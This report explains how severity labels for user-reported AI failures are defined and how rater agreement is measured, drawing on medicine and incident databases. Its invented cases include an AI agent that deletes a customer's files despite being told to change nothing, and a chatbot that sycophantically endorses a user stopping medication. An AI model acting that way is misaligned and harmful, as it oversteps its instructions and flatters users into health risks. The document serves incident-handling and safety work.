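# Severity ratings for user-reported failures of AI systems

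## What is a user failure report, and what is its severity label for?

A user failure report is a user's account of something a deployed AI system did wrong. Reports range from one click under a chatbot's answer to a page of description with a transcript attached. Most go to the company that runs the system, and some go to public databases or regulators. A large developer cannot investigate every report at once, so its staff sort them with the help of severity labels. A severity label is a level on a short scale, perhaps from "negligible" to "critical", that rates how bad the harm in the reported event was or could credibly have been.

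People who read the same report often disagree about its severity level. Most of the evidence on how to get raters to agree comes from medicine, drug safety and software security, which have rated harm for far longer than AI developers have. Three invented reports illustrate the kinds of cases raters face.

In Report A, a user asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and the chatbot gives a wrong dose. The user checks with a pharmacist, learns of the mistake and comes to no harm.

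In Report B, a customer sets an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer as well as writing text) to work on some files and tells it to change nothing. The agent deletes the files, and the customer gets them back from a backup the next day.

In Report C, a user complains that the chatbot "agrees with everything". The transcript shows the chatbot endorsing the user's decision to stop taking medication, though the complaint alone sounds like a remark about tone. Nobody at the company knows whether the user stopped taking it.

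### Flaws, hazards, near misses and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what these reports describe. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw may or may not have caused harm yet. A hazard, which security specialists tend to call a vulnerability, is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm but has not yet done so.

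Sources define "incident" differently. Longpre and colleagues use it only for real-world events that have already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses it more broadly. It describes a hazard in the system that meets outside circumstances, called a situation, and may then lead to a harm event or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. It counts both as incidents. Totals from sources that use different definitions may not be comparable, because near misses can easily outnumber harm events. Here "incident" has the narrow sense, in which harm has occurred.

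By these definitions, Report A is a near miss. The pharmacist protected one user, but the hazard remains, because the chatbot could still misstate the dose to the next user. Report B is an incident, since a day without one's files is a modest harm. It is also a near miss for the permanent loss that a customer without a backup would have suffered. Report C shows a hazard, and there may also have been an incident that it doesn't mention.

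If hospitals are any guide, most reports will look more like Report A than a catastrophe. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Whether reports about AI divide in the same way is unknown. If they do, a scale that counted only actual harm would put about four in five reports, including Report A, at its lowest level.

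### Where reports enter

People tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. Chatbot users deal directly with the company whose name is on the screen.

The nearest channel is the feedback button under the answer. In ChatGPT, OpenAI has users tap the thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Gemini has a "Bad response" button, and according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the user may then choose a reason such as "Offensive / Unsafe". Because the reason is optional, Report A could arrive as a click with no explanation, indistinguishable from a complaint about a badly written poem.

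Such a click is useful because the conversation is sent with it. Without the transcript, Report C would be only three words about tone. Google attaches the prompts and responses, has specially trained teams review feedback, and keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. In its Workspace office software, Google also attaches the documents and emails that Gemini had as context. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. Removing the link to the account is sensible for privacy, but it probably also means that a reviewer cannot ask whether the user stopped the medication.

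Web forms are the slower route. OpenAI's *Report Content* is a form for reporting policy violations and illegal content. OpenAI asks for web addresses and, if the reporter thinks a law has been broken, for the specific law. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information, and reporters should receive an acknowledgement. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, anyone, including a bystander, can report a shared conversation without signing in. These forms suit content that breaks a rule, but they are a poor fit for Report B because a deleted file has no web address. According to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, found that ChatGPT falls short of baseline expectations for reporting.

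Bug bounties pay outside researchers for finding flaws. They began in software security and still tend to focus on it. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of potentially harmful actions by its agents if the report shows "plausible and material harm". If an attacker's text hijacks an agent, the behaviour must recur in at least half of attempts. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's public bounty on the HackerOne platform covers infrastructure and code. It excludes model responses, including hallucinations, and directs people who find such problems to an email address. Anthropic gives ordinary users another address for safety concerns. Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google still wants to hear about them, according to SecurityWeek's report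 on the bounty's launch in October 2025.

So the same event can be a valid submission to one reporting channel and out of scope for another. Report B might qualify for OpenAI's bounty if the researcher could show material harm, while Anthropic would redirect Report A from its bounty to email. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* criticizes many companies for offering only an email address, which gives reporters no good way to stay anonymous or follow the case. It also leaves the company with no good way to triage reports, or decide which to examine first and who should examine them.

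Public incident databases work differently. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes the two main ones, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Both rely on members of the public to send in media coverage, which editors check before publication. AIAAIC's editors follow six steps: detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish. The three sample reports probably wouldn't be included, because no journalist has written about them. By September 2023 the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or roughly five per incident. Developers can also receive several reports about the same incident. Severity is a property of the incident, so if a developer's staff rate every report separately and then count the ratings, they may count one well-publicised incident as five.

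Wei and Heim offer a way to compare these channels. From nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, they derive seven choices that the designer of any reporting system makes:

- the policy goal, either learning from failures or holding someone accountable for them
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security
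- how far the risk has materialised, from hazard to harm event
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

A thumbs-down button lets users voluntarily report nearly any kind of failure, at any stage, to the company so that the company can learn from it.

Wei and Heim find that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People stop volunteering information when it may lead to fines. The same tension can distort severity labels. When a high rating triggers a legal duty to report, the company has a motive to rate low, and vague definitions make that easy. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers who, under investigation by the US road safety regulator, denied that the problems were safety-related. One of them later issued a voluntary recall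 for the same problems.

### From the inbox to a fix

The user in Report A might press thumbs-down, pick the safety option and type "pharmacist says this dose is wrong". At intake, the company stores the message with its transcript and checks whether it already has the same complaint. A rater reads the message and transcript and assigns a severity level, ideally by following a codebook, the written rules and examples that define each level. The level helps set the report's place in the queue for investigation. An investigator tries to reproduce the failure by asking about the same medicine in different words, then about other medicines, and counting how often the dose is wrong. The fix might be a filter, a change to the model's standing instructions or new training data. Afterwards, someone checks that the error is gone.

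Developers publicly describe how they receive user reports and what they may do in response, but they say little about how they rank them. OpenAI tells users that its Model Quality team may review reported content and apply filters or other mitigations. Anthropic promises bounty hunters an acknowledgement within three business days, followed by validation and, where feasible, a remedy. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's help page on reporting includes the rules reviewers use to rank complaints.

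Older industries have more settled routines for handling failure reports. In the models of safety learning that Wei and Heim review, a report leads to investigation, classification and analysis, and then to interventions whose effects someone monitors. They judge that this cycle is not yet mature in AI. A developer with a consumer chatbot also has to classify reports before investigating them, because it cannot investigate them all and uses the classification to choose which ones to pursue. The first severity label is therefore based on little evidence, often one transcript and a sentence from the user, and staff should expect to revise it.

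The evidence is thin because so many people use these systems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, so a failure that affects only one weekly user in a million still reaches about 1,200 people a week. Testing before release would probably miss it, because a trial that simulated a week's use by 10,000 people would have about a 1% chance of producing it.

Suppose one weekly user in a thousand files a report. That makes 1.2 million reports a week. At two minutes each, they take 40,000 hours to read, which is a full working week for a thousand reviewers. If the 1,200 people who encountered the rare failure are no more likely than anyone else to report it, they file about one report. That report represents roughly a thousand people, and if it is carelessly labeled "minor", the failure may get no further attention that week.

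### What severity leaves out

Severity is easy to confuse with several other things a developer needs to know about a report. Report B shows the differences.

| Term | What it covers | In Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm was, or could credibly have been, in this one event | A day without the files; permanent loss had there been no backup |
| Likelihood | How often the failure happens when it could | Unknown until someone repeats the task many times |
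| Spread | How many people the failure has reached or could reach | Possibly every customer who lets the agent edit files |
| Type of harm | What kind of loss it is | Loss of data, with no injury |
| Priority | How soon staff should handle the report | A decision that weighs severity and spread with confidence in the report and the effort needed |

Mixing these up causes practical problems. A rater who marks Report B "critical" because ten other customers have complained has put spread into the severity label, and if the queue also adds points for spread, the ten complaints count twice. A rater who marks Report A "minor" because the error looks like a fluke has guessed at a likelihood that nobody has measured. Longpre and Appel's template for a standard flaw report has tags that help the recipient prioritise, and it records how often the bad output appears in separate statistics. The type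 of harm can also mislead raters, because "medical" sounds grave even when the error has almost no consequence, such as a chatbot misspelling a drug's name.

Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted severity ratings to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. A slight political slant in a million answers may injure no particular person and still matter a good deal. A label for one event doesn't show that, which is a reason to record spread in a separate field.

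A good severity label is one that different raters would give the same report and that changes what staff do first. A label can meet one condition without the other. Raters who call everything "moderate" agree perfectly, but their labels don't help staff decide what to handle first. A "critical" label that wakes an engineer at night does change what happens first, but it is unreliable if it depends on which rater was on shift. Report C is a hard case for both conditions. A rater who reads only the user's complaint will put it near the bottom of the scale, while one who reads the transcript may put it near the top. Even if both read the transcript and agree, the label doesn't help the user if the company handles reports in order of arrival.

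## What should a severity scale measure, and how should its levels be defined?

Raters need to agree on which harm they are rating before they can agree on how severe it is. Two raters may both read Report C correctly and still disagree, because one rates only the harm the report shows, which is none, and the other rates the harm that stopping the medication could cause. The scale's designer has to decide which of these to measure, and make several similar choices, before the wording of the levels matters.

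### Actual harm or potential harm

England's National Health Service grades patient safety events by the harm that occurred. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* lets staff update a grade as information comes in, but tells them not to "speculate" about more severe harm that does not appear to have occurred. This avoids arguments about what could have happened, which staff can't check the way they can check a patient's condition. However, it also means that an error that nearly caused serious harm gets the same grade as one that posed little danger.

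An early scale from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a single rating for actual harm and near misses. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists its five levels. "Negligible" means minor inconvenience, "minor" means limited damage to property or civil liberties, "moderate" means injuries, "severe" means a few people gravely injured or killed, and "critical" means many people killed. Every level above negligible also covers harm that nearly occurred, so a car that kills a pedestrian and a car that just misses one are both "severe". The scale therefore captures near misses, but the label does not show whether anybody died. CSET's annotators recorded in a separate field whether harm had happened, but they marked the answer unclear for 44 of 100 incidents.

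CSET's later framework, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), separates the two by counting an event as a near miss only if harm would have occurred but for randomness, luck or "atypical intervention". Raters will disagree about what counts as "atypical". A rater who thinks few patients check a dose with a pharmacist will call the error in Report A a near miss, while one who thinks most do will say an ordinary safeguard caught it.

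*Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) avoids that argument by giving such cases their own level, "no harm outcome due to mitigating action". In its example, which is very close to Report A, a receptionist issues a prescription for two tablets a day instead of one, and the chemist notices.

A developer can record both ratings by adding one field. To see how much this matters, suppose that the dose in Report A would have left the user needing life-saving treatment, the files in Report B held a month's work, and the medication in Report C is insulin.

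| Report | Actual harm | Credible potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: wrong dose | None | Life-threatening overdose |
| B: deleted files | A day without the files | A month's work gone for good |
| C: stopped medication | Unknown | Death |

B ranks first by actual harm, A has no actual harm to rate, and C cannot be ranked. The order by potential harm is C, A, B. A developer who ranked by actual harm alone would start with B, even though the customer already has the files back.

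Ratings of potential harm need a limit, because a rater can imagine a way for any reported failure to end in a death. One workable limit is to have raters suppose that only the safeguard that stopped the harm, such as a pharmacist's check or a backup, was missing, keep every other fact in the report, and rate the worst outcome that would not surprise a specialist. Raters will probably still disagree more about potential harm than about actual harm, which is a good reason to keep the two ratings separate.

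### One overall score or one for each type of harm

The failure in Report B left someone without access to data for a day, and the one in Report C may have harmed someone's health. To give an overall score, a rater has to weigh these different harms against each other. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to rate the events in the AI Incident Database, rates each type of harm separately. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types, each with five levels. Ten come from CSET's work: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. The project later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

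MIT FutureTech published definitions of the levels for each of the ten original types for a survey of experts. The definitions for four of these types illustrate how the levels work.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to noticeable bias |
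| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
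| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression on a global scale |

Separate ratings show what kind of harm a report is about, but they do not make the kinds comparable. Mylius (2025), who built the rating tool, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that levels are relative within each category and claims no equivalence across categories. Level 3 covers one death, a loss of $1 million and a leak of 2,000 people's data, which few people would call equally bad. Yet MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level whenever several types of harm were possible. That rule stops nine ratings of "negligible" from obscuring a death, but it assumes the equivalence that Mylius disclaims. A developer who adopts it first has to make the levels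 comparable across categories, which means deciding, for example, how much lost money is as bad as a broken leg. If raters give a single overall score instead, each of them has to make that decision alone.

More types of harm also mean more work. The tracker's data contain 30 severity ratings per incident, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm across ten types, according to Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. That is too many for a person with two minutes per report, though software can produce them.

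Raters also can't judge all types of harm equally well. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, which a third party cannot directly observe. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. When CSET applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, it stopped trying to separate actual from potential harm for intangible types because the distinction was too unclear and the reports had too little detail.

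Psychological harm is the intangible harm that matters most for chatbots, and older scales cover it poorly. Of the 21 medical scales that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, six took it into account and only two allowed a moderate or severe rating for it. NHS England used to combine physical and psychological harm in a single grade but now asks for a separate grade for each. According to an announcement on the website of the charity Patient Safety Learning, confidence in the new psychological grades is still so low that the NHS leaves them out of its published data. Because the two grades are recorded separately, the NHS can still publish the physical ones.

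### Harm to one person or to society

The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the death of one patient at the top of its scale. The MIT scale puts one death at level 3 of 5 because its designers had to leave room for pandemics and wars. Both choices fit their purposes, but a developer who applied the MIT scale to user reports would almost never use the top two levels and would put most reports near the bottom. Even among incidents serious enough to enter a public database, Giudici and colleagues count 1,166 of 1,498 at level 1 for direct financial harm and 10 at level 5.

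The MIT levels also mix spread into severity, so the names and addresses of 2,000 people outrank one person's complete psychiatric record.

A severity scale that leaves out harm to society can also miss harm that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates one incident at a time and, according to its own page, does not capture such harm. Someone has to look for it in the pooled reports, but a separate rating for harm to society, as in FLARE-AI, gives raters a place to note that they suspect it.

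### How many levels, and what marks them

Each additional level lets staff separate cases they would otherwise treat alike, but it also adds a boundary for raters to disagree about. NCC MERP (2022), the index of a US council on medication errors, has nine categories. WHO's scale has five levels. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reduced the number of levels in its harm scale when it revised its reporting forms, leaving severe, moderate, mild and no harm (AHRQ, 2012). The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?* uses the same three names for harm and describes each one.

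| Level | WHO | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms found, no treatment needed | |
| Mild | Mild symptoms, or minimal or short-term loss of function; at most minor treatment or extra observation | Minimal symptoms or loss of function, or injury limited to extra treatment, monitoring or a longer stay |
| Moderate | More than minimal treatment, such as another operation; a longer stay; or long-term harm | Injury that affects function or quality of life, but less than severe harm does |
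| Severe | Life-saving or major treatment, shortened life expectancy, or major long-term harm | Injury that interferes significantly with function or quality of life |
| Death | The incident, on the balance of probabilities, caused death or brought it forward | |

Raters may disagree just as much on a scale with fewer levels. In *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in rating patient safety events*, agreement was middling with both the older version and a shorter one. Raters using the older version confused "injury limited to additional treatment" with "temporary harm", and raters using the shorter one confused "moderate" with the levels on either side. A developer might do better to base the levels on the responses available. If staff can only wake an engineer, schedule an investigation or file the report, a nine-level scale requires distinctions that nobody will act on.

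How a scale defines the boundaries between levels probably matters more than how many levels it has. The two columns above use the same names, but an extra night in hospital is moderate harm by WHO's wording and could be only mild harm by Oregon's. Cooper and colleagues found the same inconsistency among scales written for general practice, where four classed a hospital stay as severe harm and two as moderate. Their own scale classes a short stay for assessment or minor treatment as moderate and a prolonged stay or intensive care as severe.

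Levels defined only in words can overlap. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, define "high" severity by "significant disruptions" and "moderate" by "regional outages". A regional outage is surely a significant disruption, so a rater could defend either label. Measurable criteria settle more cases. AHRQ defines permanent harm as harm that lasts a year or more, and Cooper and colleagues separate mild from moderate partly by whether the effects should pass in hours or in days. Mylius found that his tool's ratings differed from a human's less often when the criteria were quantities than when they depended on wording.

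Defining levels with numbers also causes problems. The MIT bands for money stop at $10 billion and start again at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. More importantly for user reports, the same loss harms some people more than others. A $9,000 loss is "negligible" on the MIT scale but could cause a family to lose its home. Measures of time, such as days of lost function or weeks of work to redo, apply more consistently across users, but reports won't always include them.

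### Component questions and a fixed rule

A rater can choose a level by overall impression, or answer several narrow questions and let a rule produce the level. NCC MERP's index supports the second method. NCC MERP publishes a flowchart that leads to one of its nine categories through yes-or-no questions:

1. Did an error occur? If not, and there were only circumstances that could cause one, the category is A.
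2. Did the error reach the patient? If not, B.
3. Did it contribute to the patient's death? If so, I.
4. Was the patient harmed? If not, the category is D when someone had to monitor the patient or step in to prevent harm, and C otherwise.
5. Did the patient need treatment to sustain life? If so, H.
6. Was the harm permanent? If so, G.
7. Did the patient need to enter hospital or stay longer? If so, F. If not, E.

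When two raters reach different categories, a supervisor can see which question they answered differently. In Report A, they could disagree on question 2, because the wrong dose reached the user's screen, but the user never took it. A rater who answers "no" gets B, and one who answers "yes" gets D because the pharmacist stepped in. Careful raters could give either answer because the council wrote "reach the patient" for pills and drips. A developer would have to redefine the phrase for advice.

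A developer who stores the answers can also change the rule later without rereading the reports. For example, if the developer decides that permanent harm deserves more weight, they can recompute every old label from the stored answers, which would be impossible if they had recorded only the word "severe".

A fixed rule produces some rankings that nobody would choose. Under these questions, a faint permanent scar (G) ranks above two weeks in hospital with a full recovery (F), and a patient who is resuscitated and recovers completely (H) ranks above one with a lifelong disability (G). An overall judgement would avoid such results but would not record the reasons for the rating. In 2012 AHRQ moved partly towards component questions by splitting its scale into two questions, one about the extent of the harm and one about how long it would last. For user reports, component questions seem better,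 with a comment box for raters to use when they think the rule gives the wrong rating.

### Severity and confidence

A rater who can't tell from Report C whether the user was unharmed or is now in hospital may settle on "moderate" as a compromise. That rating then looks the same as one for a well-documented moderate injury, although moderate harm may be the least likely outcome. Designers can prevent this in two ways. Cooper and colleagues add a category, "insufficient detail", for reports that don't describe the outcome. Mylius's tool rates severity and confidence separately, with confidence depending on whether the reports held enough information. The separate rating keeps more information, because staff can then search for reports that are possibly severe and poorly documented, which need a follow-up question.

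Severity scales also differ in how certain raters must be that an error caused the harm. NCC MERP's category I covers errors that "may have contributed to" a death, while WHO's top category requires that the incident caused the death or brought it forward on the balance of probabilities. Suppose a user with heart disease takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice and dies, and doctors think there is a 30% chance that the dose caused the death. The case belongs in NCC MERP's top category but not in WHO's. A developer should state which test applies so that raters who agree on the facts don't give different labels.

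### Why not to average the levels

Severity levels form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. "Severe" is worse than "moderate", but not by any defined amount. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues for ranks on the grounds that precise scores for AI harm, where they exist, are often arbitrary or inconsistent.

Averaging levels from the MIT bands for money can mislead, because each step up the scale multiplies the loss by about a hundred but adds only one to the level. Suppose one product draws nine reports of a $5,000 loss, each at level 1, and one report of a $50 million loss, at level 3. Its average is 1.2. Another product draws ten reports of a $20,000 loss, all at level 2, so its average is 2. The second product looks worse, although the first product's users lost about 250 times as much money.

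The severity index that Vei and colleagues propose puts harm types in the same order as a plain average would. The index is the area under a curve that plots the cumulative share of incidents against their rank. Because the ranks are evenly spaced, this area equals the average rank, minus one half, divided by the number of levels. In the MIT data, which use six values from 0 to 5, a harm type with every incident at 1 would score exactly 0.25, and Giudici and colleagues report 0.2499 for direct environmental harm.

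Reporting the count at each level is safer. In the example above, one product has one report at level 3 and the other has none, and that remains true however far apart the levels are assumed to be. The median would not have helped, since it is 1 for the first product and 2 for the second.

### A sample scale

The scale below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real reports. It rates the harm to the worst-affected person in one event. The number of people affected goes in a separate field.

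| Level | Injury or illness | Distress | Money, data or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No symptoms | Annoyance | Up to an hour to put right |
| Minor | Symptoms that pass within a day without a clinician's treatment | Distress that passes within a day | More than an hour and up to a week of lost or repeated work, or the same in wages |
| Moderate | Longer symptoms, or treatment by a clinician, with recovery within a year | Longer distress that needs no specialist treatment | More than a week and up to a year |
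| Severe | Harm that lasts a year or more, or life-saving treatment | Distress that needs specialist treatment | More than a year |
| Critical | Death | Not used | Not used |

The rater fills in the table twice, once for actual harm and once for credible potential harm, and each time uses the highest level in any column as the rating. The rater can answer "unknown" for actual harm, and records confidence in a separate field. The levels have names instead of numbers to discourage averaging. Reserving "critical" for death and placing the loss of more than a year's work at the same level as a permanent injury are both value judgements, and a developer might reasonably decide either one differently.

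Under the earlier assumptions, Report A is negligible in actual harm and severe in potential harm. Report B is minor in actual harm and moderate in potential harm. Report C is critical in potential harm, but its actual harm is unknown, so staff should find out what happened to the user if they still have a way to ask.

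## How is agreement measured when severe cases are rare?

A developer can check whether raters apply a severity scale in the same way by having two of them label the same reports independently and counting how often their labels match. When severe reports are rare, that count will nearly always be high, because raters who disagree about every severe report can still agree about all the others. Statisticians have proposed several measures to address this problem, but their values for the same set of labels can be as far apart as 0.39 and 0.98.

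### One thousand reports and two raters

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 reports and mark each one "severe" or "not severe". Each rater marks 20 reports severe, but only 8 of these are the same reports.

| | Second rater: severe | Second rater: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: severe | a = 8 | b = 12 | 20 |
| First rater: not severe | c = 12 | d = 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | N = 1,000 |

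Percent agreement, A, is the share of reports on which the labels match:

A = (a + d) / N = 976 / 1,000 = 97.6%

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of reports that the first and second rater mark severe, both 0.02 here. If the raters had picked their 20 reports at random, the expected agreement, E, would be the chance that both say "severe" plus the chance that both say "not severe":

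E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E) = 0.0152 / 0.0392 = 0.39

Random picking would already produce 96.08% agreement, which leaves 3.92 percentage points to gain, and these raters gained 1.52 of them.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different idea of luck. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a guess between two labels matches half the time. Nobody can see which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two labels. An even split suggests a lot of guessing and a lopsided one suggests little. With p as the average of p₁ and p₂, the estimated share of guesses is 4p(1 − p), and half of that is the chance agreement, G:

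G = 2p(1 − p) = 0.0392

AC1 = (A − G) / (1 − G) = 0.9368 / 0.9608 = 0.975, or about 0.98

Positive agreement leaves out the reports that neither rater marked severe:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 16 / 40 = 0.40

In this example, when one rater marks a report severe, there is a 40% chance that the other does too.

### Why the figures diverge

The measures differ in how they handle the 968 reports that both raters called "not severe". Percent agreement counts all of them as agreement. Kappa treats nearly all of them as agreement expected by chance, AC1 counts most of them as agreement beyond chance, and positive agreement excludes them.

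If the two raters had each marked 20 reports severe but never the same report, percent agreement would be 96% and AC1 would be 0.96, while kappa would be −0.02 and positive agreement zero. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) found the same tendency in simulations. When simulated raters ignored the items and applied each label at random 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53, while a statistic closely related to kappa averaged about zero.

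The case for AC1 is that kappa seems to penalize raters when the cases they are looking for are rare. Two raters who each label 95% of severe reports and 95% of other reports correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 90.5% of reports however common severe ones are. But by Gwet's equations, their kappa is 0.81 if half the reports are severe and 0.25 if only 2% are. Since the raters are equally skilled in both cases, it is fair to call kappa a poor measure of skill.

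But a triage team acts on labels, and the labels are worse in the second case. With 20 severe reports in 1,000, each of these raters would mark about 68 as severe, 49 of them wrongly. Gwet's illustration of the problem can also be read as evidence against AC1. Two raters sort 125 people into two categories and agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, another close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive. However, one rater put two people in the rare category and the other put five there, with nobody in common. If that category were "severe", the negative score would be a useful warning, which the AC1 of 0.94 would not provide.

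Whether agreement on "not severe" should count depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner give the example of an aircraft inspection checklist, where nearly every box should stay empty and part of the work is confirming that defects are absent. Agreement on the 968 reports also has some value because it keeps them out of the urgent queue, but the team knew before anyone read a report that nearly all of them belonged outside that queue.

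A triage team should therefore track positive agreement on the severe label and report the four counts alongside it. It should also report one chance-corrected measure, chosen in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. The choice of measure can change the result considerably. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two coders labelled 1,482 posts by users upset at losing a chatbot model. Averaged over ten labels, some very rare, AC1 was 0.93 and kappa was about 0.51. The researchers preferred AC1 but also reported positive agreement.

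Positive agreement does not correct for chance. This hardly matters when raters mark 2% of reports severe, because random labelling would score only 0.02. In a sample where raters mark half the reports severe, random labelling would score 0.50.

### More levels, more raters and missing ratings

On a five-level scale, confusing "moderate" with "severe" is a smaller mistake than confusing "negligible" with "critical". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

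weighted kappa = (A_w − E_w) / (1 − E_w)

w = 1 − (i − j)² / (q − 1)²

Here i and j are the levels the two raters chose, numbered from 1, q is the number of levels, and w is the credit for that pair of labels. A_w is the average credit over all reports, and E_w is the average credit expected if each rater kept the same mix of levels but assigned them at random. These weights are quadratic, so with five levels, raters get 0.94 of full credit when they are one level apart and none when they are four apart. Linear weights, the other common choice, use w = 1 − |i − j| / (q − 1) and give 0.75 for a one-level gap.

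Both kinds of weights treat the severity levels as evenly spaced, the same assumption that makes averaging the levels unsafe. They therefore count every one-level disagreement equally, although only one boundary between levels may decide whether somebody wakes an engineer.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different raters gave the same report. Dₑ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. In the 1,000-report example, Dₒ is 0.024 and Dₑ is 0.0392, so alpha is 0.39, the same as kappa. Alpha uses whatever pairs of ratings exist, so it still works when different raters cover different shifts or skip some reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used alpha for this reason,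 since its 16 volunteers scored documents in varying pairs.

For ordered levels, Krippendorff's usual distance depends on how many ratings lie between two labels. This avoids assuming that the levels are evenly spaced, but it gives little weight to confusion between the top levels when they are rarely used. Suppose 2,000 ratings include 1,000 "negligible", 800 "minor", 150 "moderate" and 50 "severe". The distance between neighbouring levels is half their combined count, squared, so confusing "negligible" with "minor" counts 81 times as much as confusing "moderate" with "severe". Ordinal alpha could therefore be high even if raters often confuse the top levels.

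| Measure | Raters | Ordered levels | Missing ratings | 1,000-report example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two | No | No | 97.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No | 0.39 |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Yes | No | 0.39, since there are only two levels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | 0.39 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Through a weighted version, AC2 | Yes | 0.98 |
| Positive agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | One boundary at a time | Uses only reports rated twice | 0.40 |

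For AC1 with q levels, the chance term is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over all levels, divided by q − 1, where pₖ is the share of ratings at level k. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes Fleiss' kappa as an extension of kappa to many raters that needs the same number of ratings for every report. The simplest way to calculate positive agreement on a five-level scale is to group the levels into "severe or worse" and "below severe", then repeat the calculation at any other boundary that changes what staff do.

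### Avoidable harm in English prisons

The same problem occurs in medical record review. For *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), general practitioners (GPs) checked prisoners' medical records for avoidable harm. In the 3,447 cases that two GPs reviewed, they agreed 92.9% of the time on whether such harm was present, but kappa was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.17).

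Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 91.9% agreement. If the paired GPs reported harm equally often, each reported it in roughly 4% of cases and positive agreement was only about 0.16, so when one GP found avoidable harm, the other usually did not.

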